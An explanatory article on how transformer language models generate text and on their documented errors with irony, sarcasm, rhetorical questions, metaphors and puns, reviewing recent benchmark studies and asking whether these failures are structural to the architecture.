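# Errors of Large Language Models in Rhetoric and Logic, and Whether Transformers Can Overcome Them

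## How language models produce answers, and what "structural failure" means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models can solve very hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they also misread irony and wordplay and make logical errors that most people would not. Some researchers attribute these errors to the transformer, the neural network design behind today's main language models, and doubt that further training will remove them.

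### From text to the next token

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful"), and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. The model receives these numbers rather than letters. It turns each number into a vector, a long list of values, and combines that vector with information about the token's position.

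These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, the only step at which information moves between positions. For every position $i$, the layer computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query with the keys of all positions up to $i$ and converts the results into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

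Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to one, and position $i$ receives the weighted average of the values, $\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j$. In "The nurse rang the plumber because her sink leaked", the position of "her" can give most of its weight to "nurse". A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the new vectors.

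After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token on the list. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model uses the same number of layers for each token whether the question is easy or hard, which limits what a single pass can compute.

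A model's answers depend on its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to assign high probability to each next token in a huge collection of text. They then reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass a program's checks. The first stage rewards predicting the text accurately, whether or not the text is true or well argued.

### Direct answers, written reasoning and tools

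A language model produces a one-token answer, such as "yes", in a single forward pass. With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Each token of those steps becomes input to later passes, so the model can use earlier partial results. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers can also connect a model to tools. The model writes a command, an ordinary program executes it, and the output is added to the text the model reads, so part of the work happens outside the transformer.

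The result often depends on which of these conditions is used. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave five pretrained language models small computational puzzles of increasing size, with reasoning disabled. One puzzle was to decide whether a string of bits holds more ones than zeros. At the largest size, 128, the models could still solve only two kinds of puzzle, both of which require finding a single item in a list. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled solved most of the puzzles up to that size. It failed on nested brackets, binary addition and one lookup task, though the researchers suspect that the answer format caused the bracket failure.

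It is hard to make sure that a model has answered directly, without writing out its reasoning first. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in writing in the supposedly direct condition. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working under any circumstances, the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. Not every long answer contained reasoning, but on competition mathematics about two thirds did. They therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer themselves and cutting the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

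The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, a chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over when it was asked for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over forced answers. The answer-only baseline therefore already included most of the benefit. This makes older results "without chain of thought" somewhat suspect, and the problem is getting worse because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

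The effect of tools is hard to separate from the effect of written reasoning, because most systems that have tools also reason in writing. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models fill in audit spreadsheets using a command line. For GPT-6 Astra, they kept the tool the same and varied only how much the model reasoned. The share of spreadsheets that met every grading criterion rose from 23.6% at the lowest reasoning setting to 71.1% at the highest, which cost about six times as much.

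### Nonliteral language, validity and soundness

Nonliteral language is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning, as when a passenger hears of a third delay and remarks, "Right on schedule, then."

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example: if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal; Alice is a cat; so Alice is a mammal. This argument is also sound if its premises are true, which requires Alice to be a cat. "All mammals lay eggs; dogs are mammals; so dogs lay eggs" is also valid but not sound. Validity depends only on form, so Wang and colleagues use made-up words in their test problems to keep a model from relying on what it has learned about cats.

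### Reliability

A model is reliable if it gives the right answer every time, over repeated runs and over rewordings that do not change the problem. Average accuracy does not measure this. Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions ten times. Model A gets 80 questions right in all ten runs and the other 20 wrong in all ten. Model B gets each question right in eight runs and wrong in two. Both average 80% accuracy, but only Model A has questions it always gets right. A user can learn which questions to avoid with Model A, whereas any answer from Model B might be wrong.

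*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, reports both figures for this reason, and the two can differ widely in practice. In the audit tasks of Huang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 passed 29.4% of its attempts and Kimi K3 passed 28.9%, both with written reasoning and the command line. Over eight runs, GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks every time, but there was no task that Kimi K3 passed every time. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69.2% of its attempts but only 44.4% of the tasks every time.

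Some of the variation between runs comes from drawing tokens at random. Without the random draw, a model's output can still vary, because computers round numbers, the rounding depends on the order of operations, and that order can change with the load on the server. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests medical judgments, separates cases where all the runs give the right verdict from cases where they all give the same wrong one.

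Sensitivity to rewording has to be tested separately. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares accuracy on a question's original wording with average accuracy over checked paraphrases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combined paraphrases with repeated runs for 15 models with tools, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, including both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Over two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than the paper's overall reliability score. Many models coped well when a tool failed but had trouble when the researchers merely rephrased the instruction. However, the score also includes how steady a model's costs are and how well-judged its confidence is, and a model that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistent outcomes. The score's slow rise is therefore only indirect evidence about reliability in the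 sense of being right every time.

### The survey and the structural claim

Much of the recent argument about built-in errors goes back to one review of the literature. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, sort the published failures into three types:

- Fundamental failures show up across many kinds of task and are "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures". One example is a model that has learned "A is B" and cannot infer "B is A".
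- Limits in particular applications are weaknesses in a domain where people expect competence, such as working out what another person believes.
- Lack of robustness means that a model seems to do well until someone makes a change that should not matter, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question.

The types overlap. Song and colleagues class human-like biases, for instance, as both fundamental failures and a lack of robustness.

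The survey's definition of a fundamental failure emphasizes architecture more than its diagnoses do. It traces the biases to the text that models learn from, the rule that each position can draw only on earlier ones, and training on the preferences of human raters, who have biases of their own. It traces counting errors partly to the way text is cut into tokens and partly to the training data, but describes the analysis of why models fail to combine several facts as incomplete. The survey thus calls a failure "fundamental" when it is widespread and deep-rooted, even if no one has proved that transformers cannot avoid it.

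The survey is also older than its 2026 date suggests. Song, Han and Goodman presented an earlier version, *A Survey on Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2025), at a conference workshop, and the 2026 text treats GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini as advanced models.

The press coverage went further than the survey. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* described language models as "inherently prone" to breakdowns in their problem-solving logic. Song was more careful in the same article, saying that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". In the survey itself, the remark that scaling alone will not help applies only to the reversed facts. Song listed new architectures, along with better training for robustness, among several things that human-level reasoning may require. The headline came from Federico Nanni, a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute who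 did not write the survey. Nanni told Live Science that "we've basically found the limits of transformers", and called a chain of thought mere next-token prediction in disguise. That describes the mechanism accurately, but it doesn't settle how much a model can work out when the tokens it predicts become part of its input.

In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Gary Marcus recommended the survey to anyone who wants to know "why LLMs aren't the right answer", though he acknowledged that it makes this case only implicitly. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, consider the failures in long chains of reasoning "not fundamental to the underlying architecture".

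### Four meanings of "structural"

Part of this disagreement is about what "structural failure" means. In the strict sense, a structural failure follows from the architecture, and more data, training or size would not remove it. In practice, people use the term for four different claims, and the evidence bears on each differently. A theorem can establish what no transformer of a given kind can compute, but finding out what transformers learn takes training experiments. Even if those experiments show a falling error rate, the rate may never drop below some level above zero.

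The strongest claim of structural failure is that no setting of the weights could compute the answer. This is a claim about expressivity, the range of functions a model could compute with some setting of its weights. Proofs of this kind usually cover a single forward pass, so they don't carry over to a model that writes out its steps. They also require one model of fixed size to handle inputs of every length. Altabaa and colleagues note that if input length is capped, a large enough model could store a table of answers.

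Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist, which is a problem of learnability. Altabaa and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers to tell, without intermediate steps, whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. On eight-bit strings, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data itself stayed between 49.7% and 59.1% over five attempts. The researchers attribute this more to the training process than to any limit on what the network can express.

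Failures of this kind can depend on how the model is trained. The same team's small transformers could not learn to check whether a network of points contains a particular link until the training signal covered every link, not just the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, for one artificial task, rewarding only final answers can produce step-by-step reasoning if the training data include enough simple examples. Without any simple examples, the training becomes intractable.

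Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on logic puzzles whose proofs had a chosen depth. The training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of that depth. Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training when the puzzles used only "if-then", and multiplied it by about six when they also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". The researchers found no limit within the range of depths they tested, but there could be one at greater depths.

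A third claim is that the training objective and the data favour the error. The small transformers of Altabaa and colleagues learned to decide whether ones outnumber zeros, and to look up an item by its position in a list. The five large pretrained models, with reasoning off, failed at both tasks as the inputs grew. The architecture can evidently do these tasks and training can find the weights, so the large models must fail because of their data, their tokens, or the many other things they had to learn at once. The experiments do not show which. Different training might remove such an error without any change to the transformer, so even if the error looks persistent to a user, it isn't structural in the strict sense.

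The last claim, about reliability, is that a model's error rate on a type of problem can fall but never reach zero. Even a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each question, independent of the others, would answer a thousand questions without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Such a floor on the error rate counts against the transformer in particular only if some other design could get below it.

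## Irony, sarcasm, exaggeration and rhetorical questions

If someone says "What lovely weather" during a storm, the listener has to infer a meaning that the words do not state. A language model can fail to do this because the transformer is unable to make the inference, because it learned to rely on the wrong cues during training, or because the text leaves out something that any listener would need. A mathematical model of the inference makes these causes easier to tell apart.

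### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model in 2012. In this model, a listener asks what a sensible speaker would have meant by a sentence, and the speaker chooses words with a simpler, literal-minded listener in mind. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, write it as three equations. The literal listener $L_0$ hears an utterance $u$ in a context $c$ and considers each possible meaning $m$:

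$$P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u) \propto \mathbb{1}[m \in [\![u]\!]]\; P(m \mid c)$$

$P(m \mid c)$ is how likely the meaning was before anyone spoke. The term before it is 1 if the words literally allow that meaning and 0 if they don't. The sign $\propto$ means that the probabilities still need rescaling so that they add up to one. The speaker $S_1$ prefers utterances from which $L_0$ would recover the intended meaning:

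$$P_{S_1}(u \mid c,m) \propto P_{L_0}(m \mid c,u)^{\alpha}\; P(u \mid c)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours informative wording, and $P(u \mid c)$ is how common the utterance is in any case. Finally, the pragmatic listener $L_1$ reasons backwards from the utterance to the meaning:

$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u) \propto P_{S_1}(u \mid c,m)\; P(m \mid c)$$

Suppose Ann says "I ate some of the biscuits", which is literally true even if she ate them all. Assume that before she speaks, it is equally likely that she ate only a few or all of them, that "some" and "all" are the only words she could have used and are equally common, and that $\alpha = 1$. On hearing "some", $L_0$ assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2, but on hearing "all", it assigns a probability of 1 to her having eaten them all. A speaker who ate them all therefore says "some" with probability $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1}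 = 1/3$, while one who ate only a few always says "some". So on hearing "some", $L_1$ assigns a probability of $\frac{1}{1+1/3} = 75\%$ to there being biscuits left.

This form of the model cannot handle irony. The literal meaning of "lovely" excludes "terrible", so $L_0$ gives that meaning a probability of zero, and the later steps multiply by that zero. $L_1$ therefore concludes that the weather is lovely, even during a storm.

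### Adding the speaker's strategy

Earlier extensions got around this by modelling the feeling that the speaker wanted to express, such as annoyance. (RSA)² adds the speaker's rhetorical strategy $r$ instead, which can be literal, ironic, exaggerating and so on. A function $f_r(c,m,u)$, with values between 0 and 1, replaces the literal yes-or-no term in the first equation. Under irony it favours the opposite of the literal meaning, and under exaggeration (hyperbole) a milder version of it. The listener works out an interpretation under each strategy and then averages them:

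$$P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u) = \sum_{r} P_{L_1}(m \mid c,u,r)\; P(r \mid c,u)$$

A lot depends on the last term, the probability of each strategy. Take "What lovely weather" again. Suppose that 80% of speakers are sincere and say it only in good weather, that 20% are ironic and say it only in bad weather, and that both kinds say it equally readily when the weather suits them. A listener who is 95% sure that the weather is bad should conclude:

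$$P(\text{irony}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.19}{0.23} \approx 83\%$$

If the listener is only 50% sure, the same calculation gives $0.10/0.50 = 20\%$, which is just the share of ironic speakers. A perfect reasoner who can't see the weather will therefore take most ironic remarks literally.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the judgments of 120 people who saw pictures of the weather along with remarks about it. The average difference was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the older emotion-based model. For this test, the researchers took the strategy probabilities from people's own ratings and fitted $f_r$ to part of the data, so the model matched people's judgments partly because it used their data. On exaggerated, understated and rounded prices, the older model was slightly closer to people's judgments (0.044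 compared with 0.047). In that test, the researchers gave all the strategies equal weight, so the model's listener treated even "The kettle costs 51 dollars" as a possible understatement.

### Missed irony and false alarms

The same team then used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to supply the probabilities. They took these directly from its next-token predictions, without any written reasoning. In one story, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." The model assigned a 99% probability to the meaning "The student is smart".

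The model gave the intended meaning an average probability of 48% over 25 ironic stories and 95% over 25 sincere ones, so nearly all the error was missed irony. It was then prompted to judge whether each remark was ironic or literal and to interpret it accordingly. This raised the probability of the intended meaning to more than 80% in the ironic stories but lowered it to 77% in the sincere ones. The model recognized irony well, at 88% on average, but gave sincere remarks only a 55% chance of being sincere, so much of the error had shifted from missing irony to seeing it where there was none.

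The back-and-forth between speaker and listener added very little to this result. The best version used only the literal listener under the chosen strategy, so most of the benefit came from raising the possibility of irony. The model could evidently find the ironic meaning in a single forward pass, which counts against the idea that its architecture made this impossible, at least for stories this short.

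Stronger models miss less sarcasm. *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection* (Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy, 2025) used 56 short stories, each written in two versions that ended with the same remark. Often a single changed word, such as "quickly" for "slowly", made the remark sarcastic. On questions about sarcasm, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 93.3%, people scored 91.5%, and GPT-4, which was not instructed to reason in writing, scored 84.8%. GPT-4 also did worse than people on plain questions about the stories (89.3% against 94.2%), so sarcasm does not explain all of its shortfall. The human sample was small and included no native English speakers. The scores also combine missed sarcasm with false alarms.

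These stories contain all the context a reader needs, which ordinary remarks often don't. Artificial test material can also give the answer away. *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* (Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh, 2026) found near-perfect accuracy on machine-generated sarcasm but no better than guessing on real human speech. It attributed the difference to statistical patterns in generated text that the models had used as a shortcut. That finding doesn't apply directly to stories by human authors, but it is a good reason not to take a high score on one sarcasm test as proof of general ability.

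Greater size alone doesn't seem to bring models much closer to human readers. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compares which sentences 211 students and several models rated alike on 40 scales, such as how sarcastic or concerning the sentences were. The models also justified each rating. Similarity to people barely changed across three of Google's Gemma models, which ranged from 9 to 31 billion weights. But the three also come from different generations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

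Exaggeration and understatement have received less attention. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) collected 4,484 tweets, 777 of which their writers meant sarcastically. A linguist classed 64 of the 777 as overstatements and only 12 as understatements. A model could misread all 12 understatements and still classify more than 98% of the sarcastic tweets correctly.

### Rhetorical questions

A rhetorical question makes a point or expresses a feeling without asking for information. Some questions can be rhetorical or not, depending on context. "Why not?" is rhetorical when it accepts an invitation to coffee, but it is a request for a reason when someone has just said to avoid the usual route. Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025), in *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, collected 971 such questions from Reddit, all ending in "why", "what", "why not", "so" or "how". They gave models the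 paragraph around each question and asked whether it was rhetorical or a request for information. The table gives the two kinds of error separately.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Rhetorical questions missed | Real questions called rhetorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | Yes | 35% | 13% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Yes | 13% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | No | 24% | 28% |
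| GPT-4.1 | No | 45% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 7% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, trained on the task | No | 23% | 14% |

Most of the OpenAI models tend to miss rhetorical questions, which Ikumariegbe and colleagues describe as the common error, but Llama and DeepSeek-R1 raise many false alarms, labeling other questions as rhetorical. All of these models are transformers, so the architecture can't explain which error a model tends to make. Further training on fewer than 400 examples also halved GPT-4o's false alarms.

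Two trained annotators labelled the test questions independently, providing a human baseline. If each marked about two thirds of the questions as rhetorical, their measured agreement implies that they gave the same answer on roughly 85% of them. o3 matched the final labels on about 75%.

### A signal inside the model, but perhaps not one concept

A model that answers wrongly may still have information about the difference. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the internal vectors of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They used the Reddit questions and a second set of 4,997 questions from Twitter. The models only read the posts and did not write out any reasoning.

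The researchers used linear probes, scoring rules that multiply each value in a vector by a fixed weight and add the results. The simplest probe takes the average vector for rhetorical questions, $\mu_+$, and subtracts the average for informational ones, $\mu_-$. A new question with vector $h$ gets the score $(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot h$. Two other probes learned their weights from labelled examples.

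The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen rhetorical question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen informational one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using the last token's vector, the trained probes reached about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one dataset still reached about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other.

The 20% of questions that the Twitter probe ranked as most rhetorical included few of those in the Reddit probe's top 20%, even though the earlier result looks like a general sense of what a rhetorical question is. The overlap, meaning the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was often below 0.2. At 0.2, two equally long lists share a third of their questions. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 0.11, so the probes' agreement was often not far above chance.

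In Qwen3-32B, the Reddit probe ranked long arguments in which a question introduces the next point highly, while the Twitter probe did so for short, abrupt questions. The Reddit post that the Twitter probe ranked first was a paragraph of legal advice ending with a joking question. The Reddit probe ranked the same post 230th. The Twitter probe's second-ranked Reddit post was a real request for information.

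Both probes can separate the two classes without measuring the same thing. For example, height and depth of voice both help to tell adults from children, but the ten tallest people in a crowd are rarely the ten with the deepest voices. A probe can get a high AUROC by using any cue that tends to occur with rhetorical questions. The probes would also have to rank the same questions as the clearest cases, and keep doing so when the setting changes, to show that the model has one general concept.

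The low overlap doesn't prove that no such concept exists, either. Even on the same dataset, the simplest probe and the trained ones had an overlap of only about 0.25 at the top, so part of the disagreement comes from the method. A model might also combine cues in a way that no linear probe can detect. Rhetorical questions may also be a mixed category, for people as much as for models.

### Whether written reasoning helps

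Prompting models to reason in writing has had mixed results with implied meaning. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) compared prompts on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy on irony in all three, from 55% to 66%, 47% to 51% and 40% to 44%. On indirect speech, where the speaker hints at a request or an answer, it lowered accuracy in two models by 4 and 6 percentage points and raised it in the third by 2.

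A prompt based on philosopher Paul Grice's theory of how people understand implied meanings worked better for irony, with scores of 73%, 70% and 55%. As with Mistral, performance seems to depend on what the model is prompted to consider, not only on whether it writes anything down.

In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.73 to 0.65 when the researchers added two worked examples and asked for a chain of thought. The score averages the results for rhetorical and real questions, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers suspect that the longer input and the nature of the task both contributed to the drop. o3 scored 0.74, barely above GPT-4o's original 0.73, and o4-mini did much worse at 0.60.

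Older results point both ways too. *SarcasmBench* (2024) found that examples with plain answers worked better than examples with reasoning, and explained this by saying that people recognize sarcasm intuitively rather than step by step. But in *Is Sarcasm Detection a Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, by Yao et al., prompting GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to look for contradictions or connect cues improved results by 3.5%. These direct-answer baselines have the weakness that Ariel and colleagues identified, because models told to answer directly sometimes reason in writing anyway. Still, these results show nothing like the large, regular gains that chain of thought brings in mathematics, and a model can't derive a missing fact about the speaker by writing more.

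### Tone, shared history and culture

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models do worse than people partly because they usually can't hear the speaker and don't remember earlier conversations. Tone matters more for some remarks than others. For *A Multimodal Corpus for Emotion Recognition in Sarcasm* (2022), annotators sorted 601 sarcastic clips from television comedies by type. About 15% were of types recognizable from the wording alone, and another 55% were of types recognizable from the wording and the preceding dialogue. The remaining 30% required the whole video, so a system that reads only transcripts would have to guess on those.

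If missing tone were the whole problem, adding sound should fix it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tried this with the same English clips and with Mandarin stand-up comedy. They gave Qwen3-Omni, which reasoned in writing, either the transcript alone or the transcript with the recording. With sound, missed sarcasm fell by 7.5% of all clips in English and 9.7% in Mandarin, but false alarms rose by 9.8% and 8.6%. (The paper's abstract says that sound did not improve the detection of real sarcasm, which is hard to square with these figures.)

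The false alarms were concentrated in speech with a high pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic English clips had a lower pitch than the sincere ones. To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened the pauses. Qwen3-Omni and the older Qwen2.5-Omni classified between 34% and 61% of the altered English clips as sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview made this error less often, in 5% to 17% of cases across the two languages. Earlier experiments found that slower speech and altered pitch also make people hear more sarcasm, so human listeners might share some of these errors.

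Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning shows how such an error can happen. In one false alarm, the model described a "clear contradiction between words and tone" and concluded that the speaker was sarcastic. Several theories of sarcasm start from such a mismatch. For example, in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, Inoshita and Mizuno (2025) look for positive-sounding words in a situation most people would find bad, or the reverse. But they also estimate the speaker's intention separately, because a mismatch can have other causes.

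People also distinguish irony from misunderstanding, and their beliefs about the speaker affect which one they see. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), 59 participants read replies that didn't fit the situation, and half of them believed the replies came from an AI. Those who thought the speaker was human chose "irony" 842 times and "misunderstanding" 177 times. Those who thought it was an AI chose "irony" 634 times and "misunderstanding" 455 times.

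A speaker's history helps for the same reason. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that a person's earlier tweets helped to predict which tweets they meant sarcastically, but not which ones other people read as sarcastic. Recognising sarcasm can also require local knowledge. *Commander-GPT* (2025) describes a model that wrote out its reasoning and took "the pa welcome center is hopping today" as sincere. The remark is sarcastic because roadside welcome centres in Pennsylvania are usually quiet.

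Training can change how a model uses the cues it has. In *SarcasmReasoner*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on written explanations that link its judgment to the words, sound and picture, and reported better detection on English and Chinese clips. Neither this nor GPT-4o's improvement on rhetorical questions required a new architecture. The learned stereotype of a sarcastic voice seems to come from the training data, and any reader of the same text would fail without the missing facts.

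### How much the text can settle

Human readers also miss sarcasm and see it where the author meant none. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for sarcastic and sincere tweets of their own, then had three other people judge each tweet in a test set and took the majority view. The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere. They scored 0.616 on a measure that combines both errors, where 1 is perfect. The best specialized program of the time scored 0.364, though such programs had reached 0.874 on older datasets. Oprea and Magdy suspect that the older examples were unusually obvious.

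Readers also often disagree with one another. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) reports an agreement score of 0.23 for sarcasm in political forums, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same kind of annotators reached 0.68 when judging whether one post disagreed with another. Part of the variation is cultural. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian and American annotators disagreed with each other more than annotators of the same nationality did.

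A benchmark that keeps only the majority label hides all this. It also treats what the author meant and what most strangers would think the author meant as the same question, although a model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition that kept readers' individual judgments. One of its datasets has 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, labeled by 506 people. Entrants had to predict either how readers' labels would divide or which label a particular reader would choose. One team found that knowing the readers' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions the most.

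In an example from the competition's sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four readers rated the sarcasm of the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6.

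## Metaphors, puns and deliberate nonsense

A reader often needs facts about the speaker to recognize irony. Metaphors and puns usually contain most of what a reader needs to understand them, so when a model misreads one, a missing fact is less likely to be the reason.

A metaphor describes one thing as another, and the reader has to work out which features carry over. In "Her mind is a steel trap", the trap's grip applies to the woman's memory, but its weight does not. A pun gives one word or sound two readings, and the reader has to keep both in mind. Deliberate nonsense looks absurd but has a point. "The meeting about having fewer meetings will now take place twice a week" is a complaint about management, and a reader who takes it as a schedule or as gibberish will miss that.

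### Metaphor and word overlap

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on metaphors by giving them two sentences and asking whether the first implied the second. For instance, "Her mind is a steel trap" implies that she remembers everything. The models ranged from a Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights to a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The best-scoring prompt gave examples and described the steps of the task. The paper calls this chain of thought, but it cut each answer off after five tokens, so the models had no room to write out any steps.

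Four of the five datasets were made largely by swapping words. For example, a writer might change the verb in "The committee hid the report" to get the metaphor "The committee buried the report", then use "The committee published the report" as the statement that doesn't follow. The sentences are otherwise identical, so a model only has to judge whether "buried" is closer to "hid" or to "published". The fifth dataset, Meta4XNLI, consists of sentences that weren't written to test metaphor.

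To see whether the metaphors themselves made the task harder, the researchers had another model, Command R+, rewrite them in literal language. Qwen2.5-72B then did worse on all five datasets. The table also shows how many characters one must insert, delete or replace, on average, to turn the first sentence into the second. A low number means the two sentences share most of their wording.

| Dataset | Word swaps? | Accuracy, metaphorical | Accuracy, literal | Edits, metaphorical | Edits, literal |
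|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | Yes | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | Yes | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | No | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | Yes | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | Yes | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

The rewriting also lengthened the sentences by about one token or less. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the models more than metaphor does. The two datasets with the most overlap do have the highest scores. But Qwen did better on Meta4XNLI than on two of the word-swap datasets, even though Meta4XNLI has the least overlap and its sentences are about twice as long as those in the other datasets.

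Some of the rewriting was also faulty. Command R+ turned a sentence about a woman who was Chanel's muse into one about a woman who worked as a model. Qwen correctly answered that this does not imply she was a muse, but the scoring counted the answer as wrong. Other "literal" versions still contained metaphors. The study does not report how many of Qwen's 375 new errors came from faulty rewrites.

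The smaller models' results on Fig-QA suggest the opposite. All four models with 8 billion weights or fewer did better on the literal versions (Gemma 3 4B rose from 70.9% to 78.2%), while all three larger models did worse. The rewriting reduced word overlap for every model, so overlap can't explain why it helped the small ones. More likely, these metaphors were hard for small models but not for large ones. If so, the difficulty shrinks as models grow and isn't structural in the strict sense.

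### A pun with one word changed

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) includes the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" sounds like "drag on". "Fairy tales" suggests the monster, and "long" suggests the verb. Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", another winged monster, keeps the link to fairy tales but loses the second reading, because "wyvern" doesn't sound like "drag on".

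A model that relies on surface form would still call this sentence a pun, because it is structured like one and has the name of a monster where a verb should be. The model would then need a second word to justify its answer. One of the tested models did this, pairing "wyvern" with "wizen", which means to shrivel. The two words don't sound alike, and nothing in the sentence suggests shrivelling.

Zangari and Marcuzzo made four altered versions of each of 200 puns, replacing the pun word with a synonym ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden word ("prolong"), a similar-sounding phrase ("brag gone") or a random word ("tick"). The table shows how often each model gave the right verdict with the prompt that suited it best. Only DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in writing.

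| Sentences | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puns | 93% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
| Synonym of the pun word | 37% | 35% | 18% | 26% |
| Synonym of the hidden word | 59% | 52% | 25% | 35% |
| Similar-sounding phrase | 33% | 23% | 12% | 11% |
| Random word | 58% | 49% | 22% | 42% |
| Unrelated ordinary sentences | 99% | 94% | 89% | 85% |

The similar-sounding phrases are the weakest part of this test, because a person who hears "drag on" in "brag gone" might reasonably call the sentence a bad pun. The sentences with random words give no such reason to see a pun, yet GPT-4o accepted 42% of them as puns and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 58%.

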